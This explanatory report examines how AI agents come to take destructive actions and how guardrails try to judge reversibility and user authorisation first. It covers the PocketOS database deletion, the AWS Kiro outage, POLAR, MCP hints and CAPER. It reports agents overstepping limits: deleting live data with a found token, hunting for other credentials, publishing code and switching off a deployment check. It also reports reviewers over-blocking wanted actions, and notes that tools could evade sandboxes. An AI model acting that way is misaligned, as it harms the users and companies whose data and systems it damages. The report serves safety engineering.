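In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. Deleting the volume had also triggered the deletion of its backups, which made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's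 entire database* (2026) in Tom's Hardware. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Railway could therefore undo the deletion, but Crane could not. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't been able to tell him that it could recover the data. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and the data was back by Monday. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

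Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how the request reached Railway. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately, and the customer could not undo it. An engineer who graded "delete a volume" by trying it on the dashboard would have graded it wrongly for an agent.

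Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had effectively unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS had used the broadest type, and that narrower types existed but Railway's setup process had not made the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes limit a program to one workspace, project or environment. A project token would have contained the damage if staging and production had been separate projects, but he describes no token that could only manage domains.

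### POLAR: looking for an undo before the action runs

In both incidents, people found out only after the deletion whether they could reverse it. POLAR is designed to check this beforehand. It sits between an agent and its tools, and whenever the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it.

The idea of reversible actions predates language models. In classical planning, where a program searches for actions that reach a goal, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the starting state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, made reversibility a matter of degree by having agents learn it from experience. According to Kang and colleagues, Eysenbach and co-authors (2017) had agents learn to estimate whether they could reset to the start, Grinsztajn and co-authors (2021) had them learn which events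 come before others, and Thananjeyan and co-authors (2021) had them learn zones from which they could still recover.

POLAR uses handwritten maps and involves no learning. For each domain, such as an airline's customer service, a person writes a map that assigns every tool that changes something to one or more of five relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool restores exactly what this one changed | None in the airline map | w |
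| Bounded | The same tool can undo the change while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action undoes it at a named cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The tool uses something up | A single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | A delivery, a message or a handover leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

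Here w is the mapmaker's confidence in the entry, a number above 0 and up to 1, and "loss" is the share deducted for a cost such as a cancellation fee. If the mapmaker sets w at 0.9 and the loss at 0.05, the tool's score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. The airline map has no exact inverses because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number.

POLAR also keeps a record of the current state, such as which bags are on which reservation. It rebuilds this record every turn from the database and the agent's past tool calls, so the agent's mistakes about the state don't get into it.

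When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR starts with the last one, looks up what could undo it, and checks any condition on that undo against the current state. It repeats this for each earlier call to build a recovery plan that undoes the calls in reverse order. The search fails if a call has no usable undo or if two undo steps conflict over the same piece of data.

The plan's score is the score of its weakest step:

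score(plan) = min(score of step 1, ..., score of step n)

If one step scores 0.99 and another 0.855, the plan scores 0.855. If the agent adds an email, the plan scores 0. If POLAR finds no complete plan or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal. Kang and colleagues also built one version that asks the user to confirm and another that only keeps a log. They withhold the comparison between the versions because their archived results conflict.

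A drawback of taking the minimum is that ten steps that each cost a small fee score the same as one such step, although the ten fees add up. POLAR calculates the total loss, but uses it only to choose between plans that have already passed.

#### Results by agent

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six agent models on 50 tasks in each domain, three times per task, and excluded runs that ended in technical errors. The table gives the mean task reward, which is higher when agents complete more tasks correctly.

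| Agent model | Airline, no check | Airline, with POLAR | Retail, change | Telecoms, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

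POLAR helped the four weaker agents with airline tasks and hurt the two stronger ones. Across all three domains, it improved 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and domain. The gain for Gemini is uncertain. When the researchers compared only matching pairs of runs, the gain shrank to 0.067, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The retail losses probably come from blocking actions that customers wanted. Returning or exchanging delivered goods counts as an external effect, so it scores zero even when the customer has asked for it. POLAR blocked GPT-OSS-120B's attempts to process a return 150 times. The map also classes a handover to a human as an external effect, so a strict veto would stop an agent from getting help.

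One experiment casts doubt on the airline gains too. The researchers reran the airline tasks with Qwen3-8B and let POLAR accept only exact inverses. Since the airline map has none, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Reward was 0.087 higher than for an unchecked agent, compared with a gain of 0.080 for the full map in the same set of experiments. The map may therefore work no better than blocking nearly all changes. That could help a weak agent because so many of its changes are mistakes.

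Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. Task reward does not measure harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They also did not measure how often the map is wrong. If the map's author records a partial undo for a tool but forgets to record its irreversible effect, POLAR can approve the call. The cut-off also matters. In one set of logged airline decisions, 36.6% had a candidate that passed at 0.80, but only 17.6% did at 0.85.

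POLAR also never runs the recovery plan, which its developers call a hypothesis. An engineer who mapped PocketOS's system before the incident might have listed "restore from backup" as the way to undo a deleted volume. If the score had been high enough, POLAR would have let the deletion through.

### Making an action easier to undo

A company can often change its system so that a mistake can be undone, then move the action to a lower tier. Railway drew this lesson from PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes the aim as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Four common changes make mistakes reversible, but each has a limitation.

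**Delayed sending.** Mail software can hold each message in a queue, for example for fifteen minutes, during which anyone with access can cancel it. The shop could then let its agent send routine emails without approval. The delay doesn't help if nobody checks the queue, and it doesn't suit urgent messages such as login codes. It also covers only messages that go through the queue, so an agent with a browser could still bypass it by sending email from a webmail account.

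Changes to records can also be made reversible. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew about a cleaning company whose agent could mistakenly overwrite good records of jobs. He added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary folder and notifies an employee, who can undo an error.

**Soft deletion** hides data for a set period before erasing it. Railway now does this for 48 hours when a program requests a deletion, and it also delays deleting backups. This would have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. A company that didn't notice a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday could still have lost its data. Soft deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting, such as an agent setting every price in a table to zero. If the agent can also erase the hidden data, the delay protects against little beyond single-step accidents.

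An agent can work on a staging copy, which a person or a set of tests checks before it goes live. After Lemkin's case, Replit restricted its agent to development databases by default. Publishing the changes is still risky. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing an update with database changes can cause downtime or data loss without careful planning. A copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted live data with a token it had found. Three months later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

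A backup that the agent's credentials can't touch survives even if the agent deletes everything it can reach, but one stored in the same place as the data may be lost too. Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway customers can also restore a backup only into the same project and environment.

Restoring a backup loses every change made since the backup, so the loss grows the longer an error goes unnoticed. Railway offers daily backups, which it keeps for six days, and weekly ones, which it keeps for 27. Suppose a customer uses both, an agent corrupts some records on the 1st of the month, and nobody notices until the 10th. Every daily backup from before the error is gone by then, and the latest usable weekly one could be a week older than the error. Restoring it would undo up to 16 days of work. Backups may also restore only part of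 the data, as in the case Antipov reports.

For planned changes, a company can get closer to an exact undo. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents hand critical tasks, such as closing dormant accounts, to a fixed script. He told IT Brew that before the script changes anything, it can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact steps to restore it. This doesn't cover commands that the agent writes on the spot.

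A backup can restore a deleted customer list, but none of these measures can make a leaked one private again. Actions that send information to outsiders therefore stay in a high tier unless someone can check the contents first.

A company can find out how well it can undo deletions and other changes to data by trying a recovery. SaaStr advises companies to verify their backups and recovery procedures without relying on what the agent reports. An engineer who restores the database on an ordinary working day will learn who has the necessary access, how long it takes and how much data is missing afterwards. The company can then decide whether to let an agent delete records without review.

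## Estimating what an action will do before it runs

An engineer can test in advance whether the company could restore a deleted table. But the data a command will delete depends on the circumstances when the agent runs it, so someone has to estimate the consequences each time.

### Why one command belongs in several tiers

A coding agent finishes a change and runs `git push`, which uploads code to a repository, a store of a project's files and their history. The upload is routine if the repository is private, but if it is public, the agent has published the company's source code, along with any password a developer left in it. The command can be identical in both cases, because a developer can set a default destination instead of naming one each time. Even a command that names the repository doesn't show whether it is public, because the hosting service stores that setting.

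The damage from other commands depends on the state of the system. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last version the developer committed, or deliberately recorded. This loses nothing if the developer has just committed everything, but it would erase six hours of uncommitted edits, and git usually has no copy to restore.

The consequences also depend on what else relies on the target. Suppose an agent tidying a cloud account deletes a database called "test-copy". Another team's invoicing program uses that database, so the invoices stop. The agent could have read every row without discovering the dependency, which is recorded only in the other team's settings.

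Sometimes the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove the files left over from building a program and then rebuild it. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` tool looks up what "clean" does in a file called the Makefile. In one project, `make clean` deletes a folder that the next step regenerates, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

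Some outcomes are too rare for anyone to have data on them. If a command has a probability p of causing a disaster each time it runs, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 10,000, this falls below 5% after about 30,000 runs, so a company needs about that many runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that p is lower. Few companies run one command that often in unchanged circumstances. Past runs in other circumstances don't help much either. For example, a thousand safe resets of committed work are not evidence that resetting uncommitted work is safe.

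The four main ways for a reviewer to estimate an action's consequences are to rely on a label attached to the tool, apply a rule written in advance, look up the relevant state, or run the command in a sandbox and inspect what it did.

### Labels on tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The program that provides the tools, called a server, sends a list of them to the application that runs the model, called a client. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool. MCP's maintainers (2026) reviewed these hints in a blog post a year later.

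| Hint | Question it answers | Default if missing | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip confirmation if yes |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, or only add? | Can destroy | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Check the output for planted instructions |

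The defaults are the worst-case values, so a client that followed them would treat the online shop's order lookup as potentially destructive if the lookup had no hints.

The hints are only as reliable as the server, because a malicious server can label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise left each client to decide how much to rely on such hints.

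A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base its policy on the hints those servers provide. But according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

Tool descriptions can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose written descriptions don't match their code. It advises clients to check tools before exposing them to a model, and to disable or avoid any with inaccurate descriptions. Hints can go out of date in the same way if a developer changes the code and forgets to update them.

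*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that destructiveHint gave usable information for only 12.9% of 98,291 tools, which came from every remote server its researchers could reach in the official MCP registry in July 2026. The hint had a value for 65.8% of the tools, but 52.8% of all tools had both a value and a read-only label, which made the hint redundant because a read-only tool can't destroy anything. Without one publisher's tools, that share was 26.0%. The hint declared a destructive operation for 3.1% of tools.

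*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. A client that strictly followed the defaults would ask for confirmation of every call to those 122 servers, even a weather lookup, while one that ignored the defaults would run an unlabelled deletion without asking.

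A hint also doesn't stop anything by itself. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), the application can ask the user about a destructive call before forwarding it, or the server can send a question for the application to pass on to the user. If the application doesn't support such questions, the server has to either go ahead or refuse without asking, and the specification doesn't settle which. A "confirmed" flag that the model sets itself doesn't count as approval.

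The larger problem is that each hint describes a whole tool, as OpenAI's risk ratings do. One of the specification's examples is a tool that runs any database query the agent writes, so the same hint has to cover a query that counts orders and a command that deletes the orders table. POLAR's maps also describe tools, but they can at least include a condition that the system checks against the current state.

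A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's emails. It is fairly safe on its own, but less safe if the agent also reads outside content, which may contain planted instructions, and can send messages to strangers.

### Allow rules

Users can also make their own estimate in advance by writing an allow rule, which lets a whole kind of action run without review. A developer who has approved the same test command ten times may add a rule for it to avoid being asked again.

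Many of these rules are far broader than a test command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. If these are all shares of the same users, only about 1.5% had written nothing but narrower rules.

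Anthropic counts a rule that allows an interpreter as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The developer probably had in mind the scripts the agent had run so far, but the rule also covers a script the agent writes later to delete old records. Anthropic published the figures when it announced that an automated reviewer would replace the prompts by default. They measure how users configure the product, not how often an allowed command did damage.

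A narrow rule is safer but has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A rule that allows `make clean` covers both Makefiles in the example by Wu and colleagues. A rule that allows `git push` also allows pushes to a public repository unless the developer restricts the destination. Rules work best for commands whose effects hardly vary, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

### Looking up the state first

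Looking up the missing fact before the command runs can settle the first two examples. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The system checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier receives the repository's current status. A reset can then run without review when there is no uncommitted work to lose.

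Some evidence suggests that such lookups help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the repository's visibility, its git status and rules about handling data. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Since Anthropic added several kinds of context together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

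Someone has to think of each lookup beforehand. Anthropic's engineers knew that a reset can destroy uncommitted work, so they added a check for it, but no one has worked out what to check for in a script that an agent has just written. For the shared database, a lookup would need a record of everything that uses it. Cloud accounts often lack one, and a database whose uses weren't recorded looks the same as an unused one.

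*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a more general check. The system fixes the intended effect before anything runs, and a program with fixed rules compares the proposed action with that target and admits or refuses it. An admitted action whose real effect differs from the target is a silent failure. The paper scores a check on two measures:

applicability = actions admitted and correct / all actions

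safety = 1 − (silent failures / actions admitted)

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and the check allows 90, of which 88 turn out correct. Applicability is 88%, and safety is 1 − 2/90, or about 98%. A stricter check would raise safety but refuse more valid actions. The paper treats this tradeoff as acceptable because the agent can retry after a refusal but may not be able to recover from a wrong action.

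Estimating what an action will do before it runs requires a target precise enough for a program to check. "Move this file to that folder" is precise enough, but "Clean up the old accounts" is not, because the user hasn't decided which accounts are old.

The state can also change between the lookup and the action. A manager might approve the deletion of an empty folder, and a colleague might save a contract there before the agent deletes the folder. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) calls this a stale approval and adds that a call can report success while leaving a result nobody approved. It proposes that the application state in advance which changes an operation may leave behind and issue an approval that works only once. The operation counts as successful only if the actual changes match the stated ones. In tests on twelve business tasks whose approved outcomes the researchers could specify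 beforehand, the system accepted every run without a planted fault and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

### Running the command and inspecting its effects

Wu and colleagues avoid much of the guesswork by running the command before deciding whether to approve it. Their system, CAPER, keeps each project in a container, a sandbox that holds the project's files and has no outgoing network access. It handles each shell command as follows:

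1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there and records the files it touches, the connections it attempts and the output it prints. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fall within the task.
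5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

The raw record of a command is mostly routine detail, so it is condensed into a short report. In one test, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report keeps lasting changes to files, with the old and new text of small ones. It also lists attempted connections and reads of credential files. In one case, an agent ran a script named `check-deps.py`, apparently to check the software a project depends on. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to connect to an outside address, and the approver blocked it.

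Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The first contains 682 suitable tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark, in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm through planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes or a dangerous state of the project. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, which has 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

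The agent model was GLM-5.3-Flash under every system. The table leaves out two other models that judged actions from text, neither of which did better than the best systems of that kind shown. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Check on commands | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm done | Hidden harm: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
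| None | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE: fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: a model judges the request and command | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS: the agent sees its changes afterwards and can undo them | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

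The systems that judged text could hardly distinguish the dangerous tools from their harmless counterparts. Auto mode, for example, blocked the key command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe ones, while CAPER blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. The researchers replaced auto mode's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which CAPER's approver also used, so the comparison is informative about the method but doesn't test the product as Anthropic ships it. When they ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the classifier, harm on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

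The YoloFS result suggests that showing effects to the agent isn't enough. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. In the other 36 runs it undid nothing, and 33 ended in harm.

#### Predicted and observed effects

Another experiment on the hidden-harm tasks compared observation with prediction. A model read the command and the files it referred to, predicted the effects, and passed the prediction to the approver. Harm fell to 3.9%, compared with 7.8% with observed effects, a difference of only about four tasks. But the approver with predictions blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the predicting model couldn't read the code. The approver therefore prevented harm mainly by treating anything uncertain as dangerous. A user whose harmless commands were blocked that often would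 probably turn the reviewer off.

An approver still needs good judgement to use an effects report. With a weaker model as approver, the report cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model had been preventing some harm by refusing a lot. The report made it less suspicious, but it wasn't good enough at interpreting the report.

The benchmark simplifies the approver's decision. It is designed so that the hidden harm never touches a file that the request names or produces, so an approver can mostly spot the harm without knowing what the user wanted. When the approver received only the command and the effects report, without the user's request, harm was 1.0% and the approver blocked no safe twins. Real tasks are often harder because the user may have asked for the affected files to be deleted.

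#### What CAPER costs and misses

CAPER's gains on SABER are smaller, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% without any check to 48.6%. In another 19.1%, the agent declined or asked the user before doing harm. About a quarter of the tasks ended without harm, safe completion or refusal, compared with about one in seven without a check. CAPER blocked 23.7% of all commands, but because SABER has no safe twins, we can't tell how many of those blocks were mistakes.

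CAPER also did no better than auto mode on the SABER tasks about destroying data. Harm occurred in 14.3% of them with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. CAPER's advantage came from other categories, such as tampering with code and leaking information.

The researchers also revised SABER's scoring rules, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful, such as ones that read a script without running it. CAPER had the lowest harm rate under the original rules too, at 9.0%, followed by auto mode at 16.0%.

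The delay is modest, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds and about half a second added by the sandbox to an allowed command. The total model cost per SABER task was about $0.019, roughly three times the $0.006 for the agent alone.

The main limitation is that restoring the container can't undo anything that has left it. CAPER therefore disables the network and only records attempted connections. That works for a script that shouldn't contact anyone, but the online shop's agent has to send emails and issue refunds. A trial run of a refund would show an attempt to contact the payment company, but not whether the amount was right. If CAPER had been running at PocketOS, its report might have shown that the agent read an access token from an unrelated file and tried to contact Railway. That could have been enough to block the command, but the report couldn't have shown that the volume held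 live data.

CAPER also observes a single execution, so a script that deletes files only on the last day of the month will look harmless on the 12th. An attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm inside it, or divide the damage among several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. CAPER checks only shell commands, so it does no trial run when an agent overwrites a settings file with an editing tool.

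The methods therefore fail in different places on the three examples:

| Method | Push to a repository | Reset | Shared database that looks like a test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint on the tool | Same hint for public and private | Same hint with or without uncommitted work | Same hint for every database |
| Allow rule | Runs either, unless the rule limits the destination | Runs either | Runs the deletion |
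| Lookup | Finds out whether the repository is public | Finds uncommitted work | Finds other users only if someone recorded them |
| Trial run in a sandbox | Shows the attempted connection, but not who can read the repository | Shows the lost edits | Can't include the other team's system |

### Scoring a million actions

A company could also ask a model to rate how risky an action is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such ratings for 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Anthropic then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores within each cluster.

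Most calls were low-risk. Among the riskier clusters, retrieving medical records averaged 4.4 and deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, while automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2. Anthropic didn't define what each score meant and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it treats the scores as comparative, much like FMEA's ordinal ratings.

Claude judged that only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. A rule that sent only irreversible calls to a person would require review of one call in 125 on average, but the rate depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents make long series of small edits. An agent that answers customers' emails would send far more than one irreversible message in 125 calls.

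These scores also can't measure the harm that followed. Claude could use the instructions and conversation up to the call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. If an agent uploaded a file containing a password and a stranger used the password a week later, the data wouldn't include the stranger's use of it. Anthropic also couldn't tell live actions from tests. The highest-scoring cluster listed, at 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and the company suspects that many such calls were security evaluations.

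Averaging also hides rare high-risk calls. If 999 calls in a cluster have a risk of 3 and one has a risk of 10, the cluster's average is 3.007. Whether an action can be undone often depends on facts outside the call. To rate the PocketOS deletion correctly, a model would have had to know that Railway customers could not undo deletions requested by a program. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff could not inspect the underlying calls by hand because of privacy limits.

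Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a scale with fixed reference points. A 0 was a fully reversible action within the local workspace, a 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Such a scale is easier to turn into tiers, but a model still assigned the scores, after the actions had taken place.

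### The AWS outage

People can disagree about an action's consequences even after it has run, as they did over the 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 that Huang recounts. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which took down a system that customers used. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

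Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The company says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon says the claim that the second outage affected AWS is entirely false.

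The two accounts of the December event are partly compatible, since Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so because of excess permissions. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, but its statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper also reported that the usual approval from a second person wasn't required in either incident, and that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards. The Decoder remarks that this seems inconsistent with blaming user error alone, although peer review would also catch engineers' mistakes.

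Estimating the consequences beforehand would have been hard with any of the four methods. "Delete and recreate" is a normal way to repair a test environment, so a rule based on earlier harmless uses would have allowed it. Labeling the action destructive would have been correct, but the same label would have applied in a test environment. A sandbox that copies files couldn't have reproduced a cloud environment with customers on it. A lookup was the most promising method because it could have shown that customers were using the environment, but it wouldn't have shown how long the outage would last unless someone had rebuilt that environment before and timed it.

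The severity is also debatable. A customer-facing system was unavailable for thirteen hours, but customers in one region who couldn't view their spending apparently didn't complain. Huang instead concludes that people grant permission for individual operations, while the harm appears in the overall outcome. Amazon's engineers had authorised a tool to help with code, but in her view nobody had authorised it to decide to delete and rebuild a production environment.

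## Whether the user authorised a consequence of that size

An action's tier depends on what the user authorised as well as on the possible damage, so even a perfect estimate of the damage would not settle it. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a branch, a separate line of work within a project, and the deletion will destroy two days of unfinished edits. The deletion is routine if the developer told the agent to delete that branch because she had given up on the idea, but it is an incident if the agent picked the branch itself. Authorisation is what the user has agreed to, including the size of the consequence.

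A user who delegates a task to an agent states a goal but rarely lists the consequences she would accept. The agent chooses the means, so her consent to the goal may not cover what the agent does to reach it. Huang reads the Kiro outage at Amazon as an example of this.

This argument would make agents useless if pushed too far. People delegate because they don't want to spell out how to do the work, so a request has to cover some steps that the user never mentioned. A developer who asks for a bug fix, for example, has agreed to edits she hasn't seen. Deciding which steps a request covers is hard, but a reasonable test is whether the user would have agreed if she had seen the consequence in advance. Her answer depends on the size of the consequence as well as its kind. A developer who asks an agent to clear out old logs would accept losing last year's debugging output, but probably not the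 only record of last year's payments.

A clear request doesn't make a deletion less destructive, and users can authorise only what they have the right to decide. If an intern tells an agent to drop the company's customer database, the intern has stated the consequence exactly but has no right to make that decision, so a reviewer should still stop the agent.

### Two vague requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's internal log of agents that went too far. In one, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, the copies on a server that the whole team uses, then built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches.

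The user wanted a tidier project but didn't say which branches counted as old, or whether to delete them from the server as well as from the user's own computer. The agent decided both by itself. Deleting a local copy does little harm if the server still has the branch, but deleting the server's copy can destroy a colleague's work.

The request authorised deleting some branches, so a reviewer that checked only whether the user had asked for a deletion would allow the command, even though the user hadn't agreed to its extent. The agent could avoid this by listing the branches first. If it names fourteen and the user says yes, the approval covers those fourteen.

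In another case, the user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster of shared computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user clearly wanted to cancel one job, but it was unclear which one, and the job the agent chose could have belonged to someone else. Looking up its owner would have helped. If the user had only one job running, the lookup would have shown whether the agent had the right one, and the request would have been specific enough.

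In the other cases in the log, the agent also acted without asking when it met an obstacle or saw a convenient next step.

| Situation | What the agent tried | What the user had not agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| A login failed partway through a task | Searching settings files for other access tokens | Using credentials that may have been meant for another task |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Posting it on an outside code-sharing site | Publishing code that may be confidential |
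| A deployment failed a preliminary check | Running it again with the check switched off | Putting shared infrastructure at risk |

Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about blast radius, such as believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. A reviewer can identify an honest mistake from facts about the system, but needs the user's words to establish that an agent was overeager.

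### Leaving the agent to ask

The simplest way to handle missing authorisation is to have the agent ask the user. OpenAI took this approach in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It then trained the model to ask for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Operator refused some tasks, including trading stocks.

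OpenAI first measured how often the model made mistakes without these safeguards. On 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially severe:

- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk
- a medication reminder set for the wrong date
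- the wrong item in a food order

In most of these cases, the user had asked for that kind of action and the agent got a detail wrong, so a question that showed the user that detail could have caught the error.

OpenAI then tested the confirmations on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The card also reports that Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, in a synthetic test. This doesn't show that the confirmations improved.

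The 92% also doesn't reflect unnecessary questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under one label. Operator selects them and asks whether to proceed. The user had already specified the action and the target, so the question mainly offered a chance to reconsider. The screenshot shows two selected emails, but the question left out the number, which is the fact most likely to change the user's mind.

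A deeper weakness of Operator's confirmations was that the model doing the work also decided when to ask. If it misunderstood the task, it could also misjudge whether to ask. OpenAI added a safeguard called watch mode that didn't depend on the model's judgement. On sensitive sites such as email services, the software paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

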